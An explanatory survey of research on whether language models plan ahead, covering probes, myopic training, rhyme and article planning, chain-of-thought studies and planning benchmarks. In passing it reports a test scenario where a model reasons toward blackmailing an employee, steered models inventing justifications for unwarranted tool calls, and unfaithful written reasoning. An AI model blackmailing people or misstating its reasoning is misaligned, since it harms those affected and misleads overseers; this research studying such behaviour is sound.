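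The version that wrote out the shortest path did worst on the longer problems. It also tended to choose its first step by counting edges, and as on the star graph, the text that followed could not correct that choice. The two versions that fed their final vector back into the bottom layer six times before answering did best. Their only training targets were final answers, yet at least one of them learned something close to a step-by-step forward search. Repeating the same layers may make a search easier to discover, since the model only has to learn one step and can then reuse it.

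The ceilings of three to five steps were measured under harder training conditions than ordinary language models usually face. GPT-4o had only 100 training graphs, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might have raised its limit, although they doubt it. Real training data also contains problems of many depths, often with the solution written out, so a model can learn a short search and then extend it, as Saparov and colleagues' models did. Star graphs of a single depth therefore probably understate how far a language model can learn to look ahead on familiar kinds of problem. They are a better guide to unfamiliar kinds, for which the model has no easier versions to practise on or worked solutions to imitate.

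## Do language models choose later words in advance?

A graph puzzle states the goal in the prompt, but when a language model writes a sentence or a poem, any goal beyond the next token has to come from the model itself. Researchers therefore have to look for it in the activations. Some have tried to read later words from them. Others have changed the activations to see whether the text changes too, which would be much better evidence of a plan.

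### Reading later words from a single vector

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. It takes the vector h from one column at one layer and computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where training sets the numbers in W and b, and softmax turns the results into probabilities, here one for each token in the vocabulary. A linear probe can only take weighted sums, so it does little computation of its own. If it predicts well, the model has probably done most of the work already.

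In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much one vector in GPT-J-6B, an openly released model with 28 layers, reveals about the tokens after the next one. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The column over "in" has to produce "New", but its vector might also contain "York". The researchers trained linear probes and also copied the vector into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", to see whether the model would write "New York City" there. This worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to draw out the information. With a vector from a middle layer, the altered run predicted the token after next correctly more than 48 percent of the time. A table listing the most common successor of each token was right 20 percent of the time.

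The altered run received the real next token, so "New" was already in its input when it predicted "York". It also had half of its layers left to run. The copied vector may have contained only the fact that the text was about a building in New York, and the later layers could have computed "York" from that. The method also worked better on predictable text. When GPT-J was less than 30 percent confident about the next token, the method found the token after that 26 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when GPT-J was more than 90 percent confident.

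In ordinary text, the activations contain little information about words further ahead. *Where's the Plan?* trained linear probes on three larger models and found that, eight tokens ahead, they did no better than guessing common tokens. In rhyming couplets, however, a probe on the line break between the two lines predicted the last word of the second line, about eight tokens later, far better than such guessing. The activations seem to contain information about distant words mainly when the form of the text makes those words predictable.

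In 2025, Dong and colleagues treated successful predictions of this kind as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of that group's experiments. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. Before the model had written anything, they used a small probe on the last column of the prompt to predict which of four common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

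Hanna and Ameisen then paired prompts that led to different animals. At every layer, they replaced the vector in the last column of one prompt with the vector from the other. If the probe had found a plan, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. In every model they tested, it switched in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and usually the animal stayed the same. The words before the animal showed no sign of a plan either. For example, one model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", where "small" and "curious" could describe many animals.

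The probe may have picked up clues in the story that made some animals more likely than others. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a model could store its choice in several places, in which case replacing one column would not be enough to change it. But the experiment shows that a probe can predict a word several tokens early from activations that have little influence on which word the model produces.

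### Preparation or by-product?

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) proposed two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that helps only with later tokens, making its prediction of the current one somewhat worse. The other is breadcrumbs, which are features the model computes for the current token that also happen to help with later ones.

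Ordinary training rewards both. Because later columns can attend to column i, training adjusts the computation in column i to reduce the error at position i and at every position after it:

adjustment for column i ∝ −(∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂θᵢ)

Here ℓⱼ is the error, or loss, in predicting the token that follows position j, and θᵢ stands for the model's weights as column i uses them. Only the first term concerns the current prediction. Wu and colleagues devised *myopic training*, which keeps only that term. A myopic model can still read its earlier columns, but training never adjusts the weights to make a column more useful for later predictions.

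They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in both ways, as well as a third version that could not read earlier columns at all. A loss of L means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely tokens.

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 | 30 |
| No access to earlier columns | 5.33 | 206 |

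The myopic model lost only a little accuracy, so most of what a column needs from earlier columns is there even if training never rewards preparation. Wu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy on the current token the ordinary model gives up to prepare for later ones. They trained another model to predict only the current token while reading the ordinary model's earlier columns. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. At this model size, breadcrumbs therefore explain most of the effect.

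Transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it, however. In an artificial task, each position n has a random number xₙ and a biased coin. If the coin comes up tails, the model must output xₙ. If it comes up heads, the model must output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer model can do this if the first layer of each column computes the sine of its own number, so that later columns can add the sines up. Otherwise the last layer has to fetch ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once. Even when heads came up in only one toss in a hundred, so that about 90 percent of the sines were never needed, the ordinary model computed them in advance and reached an error of 0.096. The myopic model's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 it would have got by always answering zero.

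Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching matters more in larger language models. They compared ordinary and myopic training on the Pythia family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the difference became noticeable in the largest models. Because these runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, some of the difference may come from myopic training damaging what the models had learned, and this damage may be greater in larger models.

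A later study, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), found a much bigger gap in tiny transformers trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, which corresponds to choosing among about 13 and 27 equally likely tokens, respectively. The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well as the ordinary ones, so they did not lack simple grammar. The two studies used different texts and models, so it is hard to say why their results differ so much.

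Even a large gap would not show that a model plans. To continue a phrase that has appeared before, a transformer can look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. This requires each column to record which token came before it, even if that doesn't help with the column's own prediction. Rofin and colleagues point out that under myopic training, a model can learn such mechanisms only incidentally. Recording the previous token is pre-caching, but it doesn't involve choosing a later goal.

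A model can also plan without pre-caching. When it represents "accountant" to choose between "a" and "an", the representation helps with the next token, so it is a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definitions.

This affects how to interpret the most surprising result from Rofin and colleagues, which concerns Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break its vectors down into features, each of which is active only in certain kinds of text. They then removed each feature at tokens where it was active and calculated

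Q = (total change in predictions at later positions) / (change in the next-token prediction)

A feature with a high Q mainly affects later tokens. Another test examined which features linear maps used when trained to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The maps relied less on features with a high Q than on features that mainly affect the next token, the opposite of what we would expect if pre-caching were the source of lookahead.

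Rofin and colleagues conclude that lookahead comes from similarities between the features that different tokens need, not from implicit planning. Those similarities are a reasonable explanation for a small model and ordinary text. But the results don't rule out planning if it means choosing present words to suit a later one, because a feature that does this has a large effect on the next token and therefore tends to have a low Q. The linear maps also have the same weakness as probes, since they show only what someone could read from the activations.

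### Changing a rhyme before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues changed a planned word inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and observed what the model then wrote. To find the plan, they built a more readable version of the model by replacing its MLPs with 30 million features, many of which represent a recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". This let them trace an output back to the features that had contributed to it.

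In the couplet about the carrot, the researchers traced much of the model's choice of rhyme to "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated these. The researchers had expected the model to improvise its rhyme at the last word.

The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between. They strengthened features that are usually active before comparisons, which helped produce "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in the real model, it tended to write a line without a comparison, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The stored word therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

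Lindsey and colleagues then inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" into the model as it completed a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70 percent of cases the line ended with the inserted word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the usual rhyming process cannot explain the change. The model also wrote a line in which the word made sense.

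Inserting a word shows that the model can write towards a later word, but not how often it chooses one without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had no plan in the other poems or their tool had missed it. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are a biased sample of successes.

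### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Poems are a special case, but writing English constantly requires choosing between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this choice with descriptions of 458 professions and objects, 105 of which required "an". They used five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from Qwen-3, a family openly released by the Chinese company Alibaba.

All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but "a" is also much more common than "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did so less often, and the two smallest models always wrote "a". In a similar test with "is" and "are", small models worked out the correct number of animals but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so not knowing the noun doesn't fully explain the smaller models' errors.

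To find out whether the correct answers came from planning, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represented the coming noun while the model was choosing the article. When the model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an". When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five sharply raised the probability of "an". This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they have at least the beginnings of the same mechanism. Strengthening randomly chosen features did not help. Neither zeroing nor strengthening the noun features had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

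There are simpler explanations than planning. The "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, and the effect became much weaker. The "accountant" features therefore seem to act mostly through other features that promote a particular article. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is much less plausible for "is 1" in "there is 1 dog", where they found similar planning features.

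The ability did not carry over well to Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. No model wrote "la" in more than about 60 percent of the cases that required it, and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for each common task and have no general planning mechanism.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same behaviour in 23 open models, the smallest with only one billion parameters. They used a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. For example, they subtracted the average for questions whose answer was "an elephant" from the average for questions whose answer was "a whale". Adding this vector to a single column near the end of a question made both "whale" and the "a" before it more likely.

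Maar and colleagues' test is more lenient than Hanna and Ameisen's. A model passes if the frequencies merely shift in the right direction, so a small model could pass and still write "a" in nearly every case where Hanna and Ameisen's test required "an". Maar and colleagues also kept only easy questions and began each prompt with two solved examples, one with "a" and one with "an".

One of their smaller experiments tested whether steering changes only the first word, with the later word then adapting to it. They asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left if 4 out of 7 were lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent of the time. When they supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the number was not just following the verb. But this was one of the prompts where steering worked best, and over the whole test set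 it changed the number in at most 9 percent of cases.

### Why studies of rhyme disagree

Three studies from 2026 looked for plans like Claude's in open models. All found that changing activations at the end of the first line can change the rhyme at the end of the second, but they disagree about where the model holds the rhyme and whether it affects the words in between.

| | Models | What the researchers changed | Effect on the final rhyme | Effect on earlier words |
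|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a word, at the line break | Inserted word ended 70 percent of lines | Led up to the new word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Features for a sound, at the end of the first line | New rhyme in about 40 percent of lines, in the larger models | Changed, but did not suit the new rhyme better |
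| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering vector for a sound, at the last word or the line break | Last word: all models. Line break: strong only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Made the new rhyme more likely |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Whole vectors, at the last word or the line break | Last word: nearly all models. Line break: only Gemma 3 27B | Not measured |

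When the studies tested the same models, they agreed on where the effect appears. Both *Where's the Plan?* and Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B, and neither found one there in any Qwen or Llama model. Size alone cannot explain the difference, since the largest Llama model has 70 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* leaves the cause open.

In the largest Qwen and Llama models, *Where's the Plan?* found that a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from later tokens. Yet replacing the vector at the line break at every layer switched the rhyme in only 1 or 2 percent of attempts, compared with 67 percent in Gemma 3 27B. The information was present in all three models, but only Gemma used it from that position, so a probe alone would have given the wrong impression.

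An effect at the last word of the first line is harder to interpret than one at the line break. One of the prompts in *Where's the Plan?* ended its first line with "fright", and the researchers replaced the vector in that word's column with one for "fear". This is close to changing the word in the prompt, so any model that rhymes has to respond, even if it improvises and looks back at "fright" only when it needs a rhyme. A line break has no sound, so if the rhyme depends on the vector there, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position in advance.

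Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, as did Maar and colleagues, so differences between models cannot explain their disagreement about the words in between, and their methods matter. Maar and colleagues took the second line of a couplet, removed its last word and asked the model to complete it without seeing the first line. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every", which the model had originally completed with "trick" to rhyme with "brick". In all 23 models, the new endings belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. When steering had changed the rhyme, the line tended to favour the new rhyme about as strongly. The words before the ending must therefore have helped to prepare for it.

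Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model plans backward from a rhyme, choosing earlier words that lead to it. They steered the model towards a new rhyme while it wrote the second line of a couplet, removed the last word, and had the model complete the line while still steering it. They then removed the last word of the line it had written without steering and had it complete that line with the same steering. Backward planning should have made the new rhyme easier to reach from the steered line, but the model produced it about equally often from both. The researchers conclude that Qwen-3 plans forward in couplets but shows little backward planning.

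This test could miss a modest effect, because a steered model can often end a line with the rhyme even when the earlier words don't lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen also say that their rule for identifying rhyme features finds only some of them, so they may have changed only part of the plan. The results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models did lean slightly towards backward planning.

Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but it does not show when the preparation began. If a model selects "night" only two words before the end and writes "in the", the line will favour "night" even though the model wrote the first half without planning for that word. Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific word active just before phrases such as "in the night", though only in a small minority of couplets. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads carrying the rhyme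 usually had an effect only towards the end of the line. Both results would make sense if most open models prepare the last few words of a line but do not build the whole line around its ending.

The studies also use different definitions of a plan. Lindsey and colleagues looked for a particular word, whereas the open-model studies mostly looked for a sound that many words share. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between the individual words "night" and "light", they changed a word's frequency by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Larger models may be more likely to settle on a particular word. *Where's the Plan?* tests only whether the final rhyme changes, which covers forward planning but not backward planning. The researchers also supplied the first few words of the second line, so the model could not have adapted those words to the rhyme.

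Training probably matters as well as size. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models further trained to follow instructions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing does little to encourage planning, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still continues from the correct "an" in the training text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model must continue from its own mistakes, may encourage planning more. Planning increased with size within the model families tested. The leading systems of late 2026 are much more capable than the models in these experiments, so they may well plan further ahead than these results show.

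### Stored once or worked out at every token?

A model could maintain a plan until the end of a line by storing it once in the KV cache and looking it up when needed, or by working it out again at each new token position. The interventions mostly support storage, although the model may store only a sound rather than a specific word.

If the model worked out the rhyme again at each position and passed it on to the next, changing the vectors in the second line should change the ending. *Where's the Plan?* replaced the vectors at several positions just after the line break, at all layers at once, and the rhyme never changed. This fits the earlier finding that changing Claude's planned word had an effect only at the line break.

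*Where's the Plan?* traced how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma 3 27B. In the lower layers, replacing the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, this stopped working and replacing the vector at the line break started to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Changing only what these heads copied switched the rhyme 57 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for replacing the whole vector at the most effective layer.

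Maar and colleagues tested storage more directly by preventing later columns in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word, the line break, or both. The model could still rhyme when they blocked only one, but no longer rhymed well when they blocked both, so it seems to store usable information at each position. A failed intervention at one position is therefore weak evidence that a model has no plan.

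Qwen-3 seems to store the sound of the first line's ending and choose the rhyming word later. Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of a line of verse. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line and bring its sound into the current column, where it helps select a rhyming word. When the researchers activated the features too early, models with more than 0.6 billion parameters produced a rhyme more than two words early. When the researchers suppressed the features, the models rarely rhymed. The cache here holds something closer to a reminder of the first line than a decision about the second. Claude's stored "rabbit" is a more definite plan, although Claude had also stored "habit" and could still switch to it.

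A model can also depart from a stored plan when the text so far conflicts with that plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the wrong verb in sentences about how many animals were left. After a wrong "is", the smaller models still gave the correct number, producing ungrammatical sentences. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models often changed the number to "1" to fit the verb. In these larger models, a single token fed back into the input could change an otherwise correct answer.

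## Does the written reasoning carry the plan?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers or acts. This text may serve as the plan's working memory, with the model writing down each step and reading it back in later passes to work out the next. Alternatively, the model may settle on an answer in its activations, perhaps before the first word, and the text that follows may have no effect on that answer. Both explanations could produce identical text, but they predict different results when researchers read the activations early or change the text halfway through.

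### Decisions before the first word

The best evidence that the text merely follows the plan concerns a small decision, whether to make a tool call, which means using an outside program such as a search engine. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes on two open reasoning models to predict this decision from the activations just before the first reasoning token. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions. Their predictions at the start of the reasoning matched their predictions at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

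The researchers then steered the models towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of the reasoning models' decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction. A steering vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. The models often came up with a justification for the new decision in their reasoning. In one case, a user said "play baby Shark" to Qwen3-4B, whose only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100.

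So a model can write a fluent argument for an action even when something else pushed it towards that action. But the experiment doesn't show that the model had decided before it started writing, because the researchers kept adding the steering vector while it reasoned. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned than when it answered directly. On one set of questions, steering produced an unwarranted tool call 62 percent of the time with reasoning and 29 percent without. If the reasoning were only a justification for a decision already made, writing it should have made little difference. More likely, steering slightly biased each sentence, and that sentence then influenced the next.

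A probe applied early in the reasoning may also detect something less than a decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that its probes picked up general properties of a question that make one answer more likely, such as whether the events in it were impossible. In the one reasoning model it tested, probes predicted the answer with some success, but steering rarely changed it. Whether to use a tool is a yes-or-no choice that a model can easily make in one pass. A model could make that choice early and still need the text for a plan with many steps.

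### How far ahead a model sees while it reasons

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for longer plans. Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a small trained network that transforms the vector from one column and, when predicting words, passes the result through the model's own output layer. They trained versions to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. If a model had a complete plan before it began to write, the probe should be able to predict at least some of these from the model's early activations.

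The researchers tested two models on 12 tasks. Three of the tasks require an explicit procedure, five involve mathematics or logic, and four mainly test knowledge and reading. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model's reasoning was much shorter and more regular, so it should have been easier to plan in advance.

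This version of the parity task asks whether a given digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Both models counted through the digits in their reasoning. With one digit left to count, the probe assigned the right answer a probability of 51 percent for both models, which is no better than guessing. After the last digit, that probability was 97 percent for the smaller model and 94 percent for Qwen3-32B. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so a model working even one digit ahead of its written count could have computed the answer sooner.

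In a second task, the models were given a list of arrows that formed either one large ring or two smaller ones, and had to decide whether a path connected two vertices. They followed the arrows in writing. Here too, the probe could decode the answer only once the written path had reached its target or closed a ring.

The other predictions were not much better. For the next two tokens, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time. Accuracy fell for later tokens, except where the reasoning followed a fixed pattern. On most tasks, early activations predicted the length of the reasoning poorly. They did predict it for parity, but there the length depends on the number of digits in the prompt. In the ring task, it depends on the distance between the two vertices, which the model can compute only by following the arrows.

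On general-knowledge questions, the probe often found a hint of the answer within the first few tokens. Xu, Yu and colleagues consider this hint a rough impression, because on almost all tasks it was less accurate than the answer the model gave without reasoning. They conclude that models plan only a short distance ahead and have no precise plan for the whole chain of thought.

That conclusion is sound for results but weaker for methods. Someone counting chairs knows the method from the start but the total only at the end. A model could likewise encode a plan to follow the arrows from a certain vertex before it encodes where they lead or how much text this will take. Tele-Lens also reads one column at a time, so it could miss a plan spread across several. For parity, a hidden answer is unlikely, since Qwen3-32B did no better than chance when it had to answer without reasoning.

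### Easy questions and hard ones

The two accounts partly describe different kinds of question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed the reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two multiple-choice exams. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

Boppana and colleagues predicted the model's final answer at many points in each chain of thought, in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's activations, made the model answer immediately, and had a second language model identify which answer, if any, the text had reached so far. If the probe's prediction and the forced answer match the final answer long before the second model can identify it from the text, the first model has an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. They call such reasoning performative.

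On the recall questions, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, and the reader caught up only later. On the science questions, all three began near chance and improved together as DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on the recall exam and 0.012 on the science exam. The two exams differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the models once the probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on the recall questions and 30 percent on the science questions, with similar accuracy. So even on hard questions, the models wrote a fair amount of text after they had their answers.

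The probes in this study combined information from all the columns so far. Linear probes that read a single column did little better than guessing, so the possible blind spot in Tele-Lens should be taken seriously. Still, both studies suggest that the text adds little when one pass is enough to recall the answer, but that when the answer depends on a series of steps, the activations don't contain it until the model has written most of them. Plans of any length usually depend on such a series.

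### Which sentences steer the rest

Reading the activations can't show whether the model uses what it has written. Hanna and Ameisen require causal evidence for plans in the activations, and the same standard can apply to plans in the text.

The simplest test is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, show how this can mislead. They asked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first on course to answer 20. But the leading 6 is written as 110, without the initial zero, so the right answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually gave 19. If the model is forced to answer right after that sentence, the sentence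 looks useless because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. For each sentence S, they kept everything before it and had the model continue 100 times with S in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they used only the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. The importance of S is

importance(S) = D(answers without S ‖ answers with S)

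where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference to how often each answer comes up. In the example, the thirteenth sentence sharply raised the chance of a correct answer.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 chains of thought, averaging 144 sentences each. When they forced the model to answer immediately, calculations mattered most. When they let it continue, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. Once the model has decided to do a calculation, it will usually produce it anyway.

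This is strong evidence against a plan that is complete before the text begins. Both groups of runs have the same text and activations before the sentence, so if the answer still depends on which sentence the model writes next, the earlier activations can't have fixed it. However, the researchers chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. Single sentences probably matter less on problems with a more predictable outcome.

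They also found attention heads that attend mainly to a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that state a plan, express doubt or check a step. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads. This fits the idea that later passes use the written plan as a guide, although a sentence's position in the text also affects how much attention it gets.

A model may also restore a sentence that someone has removed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. In a scenario where a model can blackmail an employee over an affair, sentences that formed the plan tended to reappear, but had a large effect on the outcome once their content was fully removed. A test that removes such a sentence only once would underestimate its effect.

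### What recovery from altered reasoning shows

Models often still reach the right answer after their written reasoning is damaged, which we wouldn't expect if the text carried the plan. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning from nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and altered it at one of five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through. They deleted everything after the alteration and had the same model continue from there eight times. The model passed if at least five of the eight answers were right.

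Two of the seven alterations were harmless: a correct step written by another model and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of a chain of thought about something else. Most models passed nearly every time. The smallest model did worst, and early alterations did more harm than late ones.

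The models typically recovered by expressing doubt. After an invented fact about multiplying by nine, one model generated "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. In unaltered reasoning, about 15 percent of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead cut it to about 7 percent and caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it preserved the meaning. It also shortened the reasoning of three models by about 60 percent but more than tripled the length for two others.

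Recovery doesn't prove that the real plan was in the activations all along, because the model still had the problem and, in every test except the paraphrase, all its earlier steps. It could redo whatever the alteration had spoiled, and the extra text suggests that models did this. After a Wikipedia paragraph was inserted, the remaining reasoning increased the total length by 53 to 665 percent, depending on the model. All nine models had also already solved the mathematics problems used in the tests.

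Recovery also doesn't prove that the text held everything the model needed. The columns before the alteration keep the same activations, which may include information the model never wrote down. In another test, von Recum and colleagues had a different model take over after the alteration, 30 percent of the way through. The second model could read the first one's text but had no access to its activations.

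| Share of problems passed, in percent | Continued by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Continued by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 97.1 |
| Reasoning begun by QwQ-32B | 67.1 | 99.3 |

QwQ-32B did almost as well with the small model's reasoning as with its own, so it didn't need hidden state from the beginning of the work. But it could have solved these problems from scratch. The small model gained less than two points from the strong model's opening, so the opening can't have contained much of the solution in a form the small model could use. The result depended mostly on which model did the remaining work.

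Tests that insert sentences also tend to underestimate the text's influence, because a model may notice that the sentences don't belong. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that raised doubts or alternatives. Handwritten sentences and ones copied from other chains of thought changed the outcome very little on average. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

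A more direct test makes a change that the model can't ignore as a mistake. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) ran such a test on a system that controls a robot and writes out its reasoning before the robot moves. Swapping one object for another in the reasoning, while keeping the instruction correct, lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points. When the swap was in the instruction instead, reasoning that named the right object restored 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. The robot's actions therefore depended on both the written reasoning and the instruction. For tasks that need many serial steps, He and colleagues' filler experiment provides even stronger evidence, because accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the chain had no content.

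### Reasoning models on planning benchmarks

If written reasoning supplies the memory and serial steps for planning, models that reason should plan much better than models that answer directly. For several years, the usual test was *PlanBench* (2022). In its best-known puzzle, Blocksworld, a model must give a series of moves that turns some stacks of blocks into a given arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld, a variant, gives the actions and relations misleading names so that a model can't rely on familiar words. GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT-3 failed most of the Blocksworld tests.

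OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8 percent of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8 percent of the Mystery ones, where earlier models had solved a few percent at most. When the names were random strings, it solved 37.3 percent, while earlier models had solved none. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that o1-preview's performance fell quickly as plans got longer.

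Those problems had at most five blocks and 16 moves. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand moves. The models could not use any tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the table includes Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planning program in the study.

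| Tasks solved out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 answer without a separate reasoning phase, while the other three language models reason before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. An earlier open model, QwQ-32B, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem, according to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026).

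GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in more than its reasoning, so a fairer comparison uses one model with and without reasoning. *BANGLAPLAN* (October 2026), a benchmark of planning under constraints in Bengali, tested Qwen3.5-27B this way. The model's score rose from 30.9 percent without reasoning to 80.3 percent with it. The lower score overstates how well the model planned, because just over half of it came from correctly answering that no plan was possible. Accuracy on the plans themselves rose from 19.5 to 76.9 percent. The best score was 98.7 percent, from GPT-6.1 Sol with reasoning.

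These results show that written reasoning helps a great deal, but a long plan doesn't always require much lookahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the stacks from scratch, a simple method that works for any number of blocks. GPT-5's longest valid plan, at 1,729 steps, was for operating lifts, where a planner can serve one passenger after another. In Sokoban, where one bad push can ruin a level, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of 45 tasks, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. Written reasoning may be more useful for keeping track of a long plan than for searching among many alternatives.

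### Text that works without explaining itself

A text can carry a computation without being a full account of it, like the whiteboard in Levy and colleagues' comparison. So the planning could still happen in the written reasoning, even though many studies have found that such reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out or misstates what led to the answer.

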